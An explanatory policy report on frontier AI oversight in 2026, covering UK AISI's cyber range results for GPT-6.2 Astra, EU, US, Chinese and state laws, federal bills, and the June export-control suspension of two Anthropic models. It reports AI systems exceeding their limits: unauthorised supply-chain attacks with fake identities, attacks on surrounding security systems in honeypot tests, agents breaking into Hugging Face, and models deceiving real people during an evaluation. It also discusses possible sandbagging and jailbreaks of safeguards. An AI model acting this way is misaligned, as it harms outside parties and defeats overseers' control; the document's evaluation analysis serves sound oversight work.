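That model was GPT-6.2 Astra, and one of the tests was Zero Energy, the hardest cyber range that UK AISI had built. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks and defence. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an easier range called The Last Ones, which imitates a small and weakly defended company. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Zero Energy has stronger security controls and its designers didn't plant a way in, so a model has to find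 a route they didn't know was there.

UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
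| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen in its ranges before. UK AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

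OpenAI released the two Astra models about two months apart, and the newer one needed less than 40% of the older one's time and money. If a government had set its threshold by the cost of an attack in September, that threshold would have been out of date by November.

The model succeeded in all 12 runs. If its true success rate on this network were 78%, that would happen only about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), so the true rate is probably higher. This estimate assumes the runs are independent and applies only to this network. More runs on Zero Energy would provide little evidence about how the model would do against a different company.

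The task was easier than a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the simulation had no security team watching for intruders and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The missing defenders may matter a lot, because the attack lasted more than 15 hours in a median run, and a team that noticed it in the second hour could have stopped it.

UK AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the results therefore do not reflect what an ordinary user could do with the public version. The test still helps in judging the danger from stolen weights, but it can't show whether the safeguards work.

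GPT-6 Astra looked less formidable in tests by another evaluator, the private company Irregular, which gave it and GPT-5.6 Sol challenges on real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39% of the Hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any in the Elite tier. GPT-6 Astra therefore has a perfect score on one difficult test and a zero on part of another, so whoever chooses the benchmark has a large influence on which models pass the threshold.

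OpenAI had already rated both Astra models Critical for cyber ability, and UK AISI said its results supported that rating. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within about a week of the tests, and UK AISI published the Zero Energy results roughly two weeks after that. The public evidence came too late to inform any debate about the launch, but defenders could still use it. The NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) and urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments, as Zorz reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). If the NSA finds something similar with its classified benchmark, hospitals and water companies may never learn of it.

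### When a second tester disagrees

Government testers can add the most when they look for something the developer did not. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that best kept to its instructions and limits. Part of the evidence came from "honeypot" tests, which tempt a model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. The company had modelled the tests on an earlier incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

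Four weeks later, UK AISI published contrary results. It tested for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people build on. GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of this kind in 29.2% of the simulations (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). It created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects. AISI found that it did this more often than earlier OpenAI models.

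Both results can be correct, because the scenarios differed. OpenAI tested for a repeat of a failure it knew about, and the model passed. UK AISI tested for a different kind of misconduct and found that the newer model was worse. Someone who read only OpenAI's post would have formed too favourable a view of the model.

Government tests can cause harm. During a UK AISI cyber evaluation, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions and tried to deceive real people in outside organisations, according to RANE's (2026) summary of the institute's 4 August report. On 1 October, UK AISI described changes to the security of its tests and acknowledged that work remained. A body that tests dangerous models needs containment as good as the developer's, which a small agency may struggle to afford.

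### How the objections hold up

The American scheme assesses only cyber ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would never become a covered frontier model. Defenders of the scheme can argue that the NSA knows more about cyberattacks than about biology, and that a cyber test gives a clear result because the model either gets into the network or doesn't. These are good reasons to start with cyber ability, but the scheme leaves the other dangers to CAISI's voluntary agreements and the developers' own tests.

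Critics also worry that 30 days is too short. It may be enough time to run tests that already exist. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, from 10 to 13 November. But building the Zero Energy test took five months, and two models solved it the first time the institute used it, so the agencies need a stock of harder tests ready before each model arrives.

A longer window would also do little about changes made to a model after testing. UK AISI tested one version of Claude Mythos Preview before release, then received a newer one that performed better on cyber tests. AISI reported that the newer version was the first model to complete both of the cyber ranges it had at the time. Testers took six hours to develop a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request they tried. OpenAI updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept UK AISI from verifying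 the final version, according to The Decoder. Continued access after release would help more in such cases. NIST's earlier agreements provided for it, but the executive order's 30 days cover only the time before release.

A harder problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. A model can't fake a break-in, so the Zero Energy successes show real ability whether or not the models recognised the network as a simulation. Failure and good conduct are ambiguous. GPT-6 Astra's clean record in OpenAI's honeypots could mean that it stays within limits or that it recognised the trap. A benchmark score below the NSA's threshold could mean that a model lacks the ability or that it held back on purpose, and testers would need other evidence, such as records of the model's reasoning, to tell which.

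The government has a strong case for keeping its test questions secret, but a weak one for keeping the rules secret. Once questions become public, they can end up in a model's training data, and a high score may then show only that the model has seen the answers. OpenAI worried about this when Astra scored 100% on the public benchmark ExploitBench, so it built a private version from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The government could keep its questions secret and still publish who takes part, how long reviews last and what follows when a model passes the threshold. UK AISI published the design and results of its hardest range.

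### Independent assessors and published criteria

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists paper by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, argues that secrecy also makes it harder to catch mistakes by the NSA, whose director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The paper proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centres to assess the evidence independently, while officials with security clearance would still make the final decision. These centres are nonprofit institutions that work mainly for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

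The extra step would take time and money. Liu considers this manageable because the centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and contracts with the department. They also don't depend on AI developers for funding, so they have no commercial stake in whether a model passes.

The assessors' independence from the government is less clear. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and already pays for much of their work. Such a centre could catch a technical error in the benchmark, and its staff would probably have little to fear from reporting it. It would find it much harder to object if the NSA were under political pressure to approve a model or hold one back. The proposal would work better if Congress or an inspector general also received the assessors' findings.

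Liu also wants NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners based on what an organisation does. The order contains no selection criteria, so a regional power company that isn't chosen can't tell whether it failed a security check or didn't know the right people. This proposal would be easier to adopt than the plan for assessors because it needs no new body and would reveal nothing about the classified benchmark.

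## Laws in force and bills before the US Congress

Under the executive order, the NSA can test a model but can't block its release. Whether anyone else can depends on statutes, which vary widely between jurisdictions as of December 2026. The European Commission can restrict or recall a model already on the market. Chinese regulators decide whether an AI service may open to the public. California and New York require developers to publish and report certain information, but their frontier AI laws don't let any official hold back a model. The US Congress has passed no law on frontier models, though three proposals before it would each let the federal government block a model.

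### The EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual additions and multiplications). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will, so the Commission can receive notice well before release.

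The developer must test the model, including by deliberately attacking it, reduce the systemic risks it finds, and protect the model and its hardware against intruders. These duties continue after release, when the developer must also report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay".

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, turns the Act's brief requirements into specific procedures. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show compliance with the Act in some other way. A signatory writes a safety framework and normally sends the AI Office a report on each new model by the time of release. Its first report of an incident is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of the weights), ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to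 health, property or the environment.

The reporting duty has deadlines, but it applies only to serious incidents, and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds the scope of that term uncertain. LawAI suggests this uncertainty may be part of the reason OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. It recommends interpreting the definition in light of its purpose and giving companies more reason to report voluntarily.

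The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and then ask the developer to fix a problem or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act uses the word "ask", but a developer that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is up to €600 million.

These rules do not amount to a licence, because a developer can file its report and launch the same day, leaving the Commission to examine the model after release. The Commission's known enforcement since August consists of requests for information, including the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents. It can recall a model, but a unit of a few dozen people would have to build the case while customers were already relying on the model.

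### California, New York and Illinois

An earlier and stronger California bill, SB 1047, would have made developers liable if their models caused or materially enabled "critical harms", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It would also have required developers to build in a way to shut a model down completely, and cloud providers to monitor customers who were developing AI. The shutdown rule alarmed supporters of open models because a developer can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

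SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, dropped the liability and shutdown provisions and kept to disclosure. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers of such models must publish a transparency report each time they release a new one of that scale. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

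New York's amended RAISE Act closely follows California's law but gives developers less time to report incidents and sets higher fines for repeat violations. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Training threshold | First incident report | Maximum fine | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Restriction, withdrawal or recall after release |
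| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |

Illinois has a third measure, SB 315, and OpenAI has said the three states' measures share requirements. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* likewise describes an emerging consensus, in the states and abroad, centered on developers adopting and publishing safety frameworks.

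Outsiders can compare a company's conduct with the commitments in its published framework, and under SB 53 California can now fine the company for breaking them. But the fines are small, with a maximum per violation of 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the law's revenue threshold.

The state definitions also leave out near misses. They cover a catastrophic risk only if the deaths, injuries or damage would come from a single incident, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A "critical safety incident" mostly requires that someone has already been harmed, with an exception for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. Under SB 53, a developer would not have to report the theft of a model's weights unless the theft had already caused death or injury. The EU's code gives signatories five days to report such a theft.

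### China's registration system

China requires approval before a public launch, though mainly for a different purpose. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. In practice, a company with its own model submits its test results and waits for the regulator to add the service to a public register before launching. Companies that build on an already registered model follow a lighter procedure.

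China's regulator can stop a release by not registering the service. The required tests focus on a model's output, especially on politics and other content that Chinese law forbids. A model could pass them and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. The rules also exempt research and internal use that doesn't reach the public, so they don't cover a developer's strongest model during its first weeks or months, when it is used only internally.

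On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. These standards could cover training and internal use, but they are only planned so far, and the registration system remains the main control on releases.

### Why the federal bills now spare state laws

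The American bills began with the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft released in June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would have preempted, or overridden, state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could preempt all three state laws on frontier developers.

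The draft was stricter than the state laws in that an incident could count as critical before anyone had suffered harm. But the Future of Privacy Forum points out that the draft covered only developers with revenue above $50 million, while the state laws put some duties on frontier developers of any size.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the draft was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but opposed it as written, judging that the loss of state laws outweighed the gains (Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, said that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

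Another objection to preemption is practical. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that a federal law can override state laws on the day it takes effect, while the test methods and trained assessors meant to replace them take years to build. Until then, developers would be subject to neither the state laws nor a working federal system. Khan was writing about a proposal by OpenAI, but the same gap would arise under any federal law that overrode state laws before its replacement was ready.

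On 23 July, seven weeks after releasing the draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The post *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the speed as surprising. The bill sorted developers into tiers by size and required risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It also narrowed the draft's preemption of state law. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that the bill would have displaced new state rules on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, while generally leaving states free to regulate how people deploy and use AI.

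Trahan revised the bill in November. As of December, neither her version nor the two rival bills would override stronger state laws. Obernolte has not signed on to the revision, although Trahan says they are still talking.

### Three bills that could block a model

The revised FRONTIER Act now competes with two newer proposals. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. Hashim and colleagues compare the three proposals, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

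| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Can the government block a model? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does every release need approval? | No | Yes | No, but models must meet federal safety standards |
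| Limits on the pace of capability growth | None | None | CAISI could require them |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

Under FRONTIER, companies would have to let outsiders examine their models, but no federal standard would define a safe model, and the government would have to justify each intervention. MONITOR would instead put the burden on developers. They would need the regulator's approval before releasing a covered model, so the model would stay unreleased if the regulator did nothing.

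Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR in effect formalises what the Trump administration already does. That may overstate current practice, since the public record does not show that developers need approval. MONITOR would certainly add a legal requirement that a company could read in advance.

SAFE falls between the other two on approval and goes further than either on almost everything else. It would place government evaluators inside the companies, let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and impose civil penalties on companies that broke the rules. A press release from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" and promises due process for developers.

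The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If an agent left its test environment and damaged a hospital's records, the hospital could seek compensation from the developer even though nobody had told the agent to go there. How much this adds will depend on what the hospital has to prove, since an agent's path through several companies' systems may be hard to reconstruct and the developer would hold most of the records.

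SAFE's most unusual provision would let CAISI require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, or limit the inputs used to develop them, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues interpret this as letting CAISI ban fully automated AI research, also called recursive self-improvement, in which models improve their successors without people directing the work.

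Limits on inputs would probably be easier to enforce than limits on capability, because an inspector can count chips and hours of computing, but capability has no agreed unit. Khan notes that there is also no accepted way to measure recursive self-improvement. CAISI would still need both kinds of limit, since a company that found a more efficient training method could produce a much stronger model without exceeding its computing limit. The capability limits would rest on weak measurements for some time.

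In September, a coalition of campaign groups including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute set out its minimum requirements for any federal law in a letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The groups asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent evaluation before both internal and external use, and freedom for states to go further. SAFE would meet all three demands, but FRONTIER would not meet the demand for binding government standards.

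SAFE's main weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If major models keep coming out about every 110 days, a developer would release around five in that time. During those months the Secretary could stop a model but would lack the evaluators, standards and test results that ought to inform the decision.

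### The chances of a vote

Eleven AI bills cleared committee in Congress over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate that month, John Kennedy was preparing a bill to require a "kill switch", Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had a safety bill, but none of these proposals had a date for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which would create a federal evaluation programme run by the Energy Department.

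A House bill from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). This would complement a power to block models, because an order to stop a model has little effect if its developer can't carry it out quickly.

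The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then lapses. Sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in a Congress that Democrats control. That helps FRONTIER and MONITOR, which currently have no Republican sponsor. The president can still veto a bill, however, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so Maloy's support for SAFE matters beyond a single vote.

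### What OpenAI and Anthropic want

Two of the companies that these bills would regulate have written their own proposals. OpenAI published a federal framework in June 2026, which Khan's commentary examines. The framework would turn the requirements that the state laws share into federal law, preempt the states, and make CAISI's evaluation mandatory before a release. But CAISI could not block the model, and the developer could launch it if CAISI missed its deadline.

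The effectiveness of a mandatory test of this kind depends on the agency that carries it out. With enough staff, CAISI could give the public and Congress a serious assessment of every new model, and a company would find it awkward to launch a model after a bad assessment. But CAISI is weak at present, so the deadline could plausibly pass without a serious assessment, and the law would then change very little.

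Khan also finds that the framework leaves its main terms undefined, including "severe risk," which triggers the duties on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability. Khan cites a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure as a precedent. Four years after it passed, officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report.

Disclosure could start soonest, because the companies' published frameworks, SB 53 and the EU's code already provide templates. Khan still sees a gap, because a company would write its own report and decide what to redact, while the annual auditor would check whether the company had followed its framework, not whether the report was complete. The remedy would be to file an unredacted copy with a regulator and have someone rule on disputed redactions.

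Anthropic's position is harder to determine because it has put forward three versions. In June, Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that failed their tests. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. The draft is noticeably weaker than the June proposals, although a spokesperson said that it represented them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

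The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine the companies, which could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to report it.

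To stop the model, the Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal court. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluators' findings, and the court would defer to neither. The judge would also have to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, pointed out that the draft does not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use.

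Bullock attacked the draft for letting evaluators certify themselves without meeting any standards, which would lead them to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe. The draft would also override the state laws on frontier AI and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that a court order against a model would probably become harder to get.

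Hashim credits the draft for its rules on company security, models that escape containment, and automated AI research, all of which improve on the July version of FRONTIER. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, responded to the criticism by saying the company would revise the preemption language, which he called "not precise enough".

Anthropic has a fair reason to want a judge involved, because the administration forced it to suspend a model in June. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the company feared enforcement against itself more than it worried about whether the government could enforce rules on everyone. Court review is possible without the imbalance that Calvin identified. The draft could have required the judge to weigh both kinds of harm and allowed a short emergency halt while the case was heard.

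Amodei's third version came in November, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It is closer to SAFE than to the October draft. Amodei wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training as well as releases. A company with a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Because the wait applies to internal use, a company couldn't meet it just by delaying the public launch. Amodei opposes a general pause.

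### The case against licensing

Among these proposals, only MONITOR would require approval for every release. OpenAI once called for licences for powerful models, as CSIS notes, but its June framework has no such requirement. The arguments against licensing also apply, though less strongly, to any law that lets the government block a model.

Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates, is the most familiar of these risks. Axios's *AI leaders beg* reports that David Sacks used the term for Amodei's November plan. The risk is greater in a field where companies know far more than officials. Khan warns that an agency which keeps updating its standards is constantly open to influence from the most technically capable party involved, and OpenAI's framework would have CAISI develop its methods with the firms it evaluates. A start-up that reached the frontier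 might then have to pass a test that its larger rivals had helped to design.

High thresholds partly address this concern. A company that can pay to train a frontier model can usually pay to have it tested, and the July version of FRONTIER put its duties mainly on the largest developers. But Khan stresses that this protection depends on where the threshold lies and who pays for the tests. It also weakens as training gets cheaper. Open procedures also make it harder for an agency to quietly favour one company. American agencies normally have to publish a proposed binding rule, take comments and give reasons for the final version.

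Capture is also a risk with private evaluators. An evaluator whom the developer chooses and pays has at least as much reason to please the developer as a civil servant does, so on this point SAFE's government evaluators look safer. Khan suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be quicker to set up and more independent than a new private industry of assessors.

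Delay is a more concrete drawback. Suppose five developers each release a major model every 110 days and each review takes 30 days. The agency would then do about 17 reviews a year, with an average of one or two under way at a time. A modest staff could manage that if the tests were ready beforehand. For the developer, 30 days is more than a quarter of the time until its next model, which is a serious commercial loss if a foreign rival faces no such wait. Running the review alongside the developer's own testing would reduce the loss. A deadline would protect the developer from an agency that fails to act, but if a missed deadline counts as approval, the licence has the same weakness as OpenAI's scheme.

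Another objection is that fixed rules can't keep up with the technology. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, which promotes independent verification, argued in a statement carried by Capitol Releases for a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Competition could well produce better tests than a single agency would. But developers would be the customers, and a developer may prefer an easy test to a good one. Bullock raised the same objection to Anthropic's draft. The verifiers would need an official who could bar them from operating, or real liability when a model they had approved caused harm.

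A regulator that had to approve or refuse every model would also sometimes be guessing, because even evaluators with good access lack agreed methods for measuring loss of control. It could refuse models whenever it was unsure, which would hold back useful ones, or approve them whenever it found nothing wrong, which would give official approval to models that are poorly understood. A law that lets the government intervene on evidence of danger avoids giving that approval, but it allows a model to be released when nobody has looked hard enough to find the evidence.

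A licensing requirement gives the executive branch power over particular companies. An administration could delay a licence for a developer that had criticised it, or speed one up for a developer that had supported it, and either would be hard to prove if the testing were secret. The usual protection is a statute that lists the permitted grounds for refusal, requires written reasons, and lets the company appeal quickly to a court. Without such a statute, officials who want to stop a model have to use powers that Congress wrote for other purposes.

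## The US order that took two Claude models offline in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, with no statute for recalling an AI model, the US Commerce Department used export control law to take two Anthropic models offline. Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days earlier.

### From release to restoration

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with the strongest safeguards the company had ever used. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

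According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private testers and the company's own teams had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before the launch. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had also approved the release.

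At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, which immediately required the company to have a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaking it. Within hours, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, including Americans, but kept its older models available.

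Before issuing the order, the administration tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, one official told Axios, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the list at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

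By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the government early access to future models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint testing. When the controls ended, it was unclear which of these steps had satisfied the Commerce Department, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

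### Why a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

Lutnick's letter did not tell Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order gave it no time to build one. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that the sign-up process doesn't ask for nationality and that users can easily disguise their location. An American could also query the model and forward the answers to a foreigner.

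Anthropic also had little chance of tracing all use by business customers on a Friday evening, because many of them reach a model through other software, such as a sales platform or a coding agent, that staff in several countries share. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned customers that a foreign employee's indirect use through such a tool could count as well.

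The rule could also have locked out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the safeguards. It didn't cover citizens or permanent residents, who include many people born abroad. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) therefore overstate its effect in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* when they cite a foreign-born share of up to 70% among technical staff as evidence that it excluded most engineers at American labs.

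The June 26 exemption avoided having to sort users by nationality by naming organisations. It covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A list works for a hundred organisations but not for a product with hundreds of millions of users. When Fable 5 returned, it was open to foreigners again, and Anthropic announced no nationality check. Officials seem to have cared mainly about the safeguards, and nationality mattered because export law let them control foreigners' access.

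### Is using a hosted model an export?

Export control law covers know-how as well as goods. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in its office, the law can treat this as an export to the engineer's home country, called a "deemed export".

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs a licence and takes effect without public consultation. The Commerce Department has sent these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found this one unprecedented in its breadth.

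He cited two legal grounds. The first is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation on goods and technology that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown notes that nobody had used the second ground before to require a licence for every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

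Whether either ground covers a hosted model depends on what the company transfers. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers three possibilities.

The weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself. But customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, so a control on weights would affect foreign employees who handle them but not ordinary users.

The model's answers are a more promising basis for controlling customers. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and an answer that helped someone build a controlled cyberweapon could plausibly qualify. Another analysis in Just Security gives the example of code for a missile guidance system. A recipe or a cover letter would not qualify, however, and Lutnick's order made no distinction between kinds of answer. Nor did it identify any controlled item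 that the models' answers would help to make, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

The order restricted access itself, and the department's own record suggests it lacks the power to do that. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

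The department could reply that access gives away more than it seems to, because a foreign lab can ask a model a vast number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this with compiled software, which a skilled person can sometimes turn back into source code. The regulations still don't treat giving compiled software to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison is good but not conclusive, because distillation may be much easier than reverse engineering, and Anthropic has itself complained that foreign labs do it.

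On balance, the law gives fair support for controlling some dangerous answers but weak support for barring every foreigner from all use. Rozenshtein found the authority plausible overall but thought a blanket ban would have to rest on a finding that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless sets out the case for acting before that is settled: if a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous cyber abilities, the cautious course is to stop the export and examine the technical merits later.

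No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and the controls ended a week later. Legion then dropped its case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). An 18-day order can do a lot of commercial damage and end before a judge rules on it, so a developer subject to one has more reason to negotiate than to sue.

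### The dispute over the jailbreak

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

David Sacks, defending the administration, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In his letter, Lutnick gave fear of foreign military intelligence as the reason for the controls.

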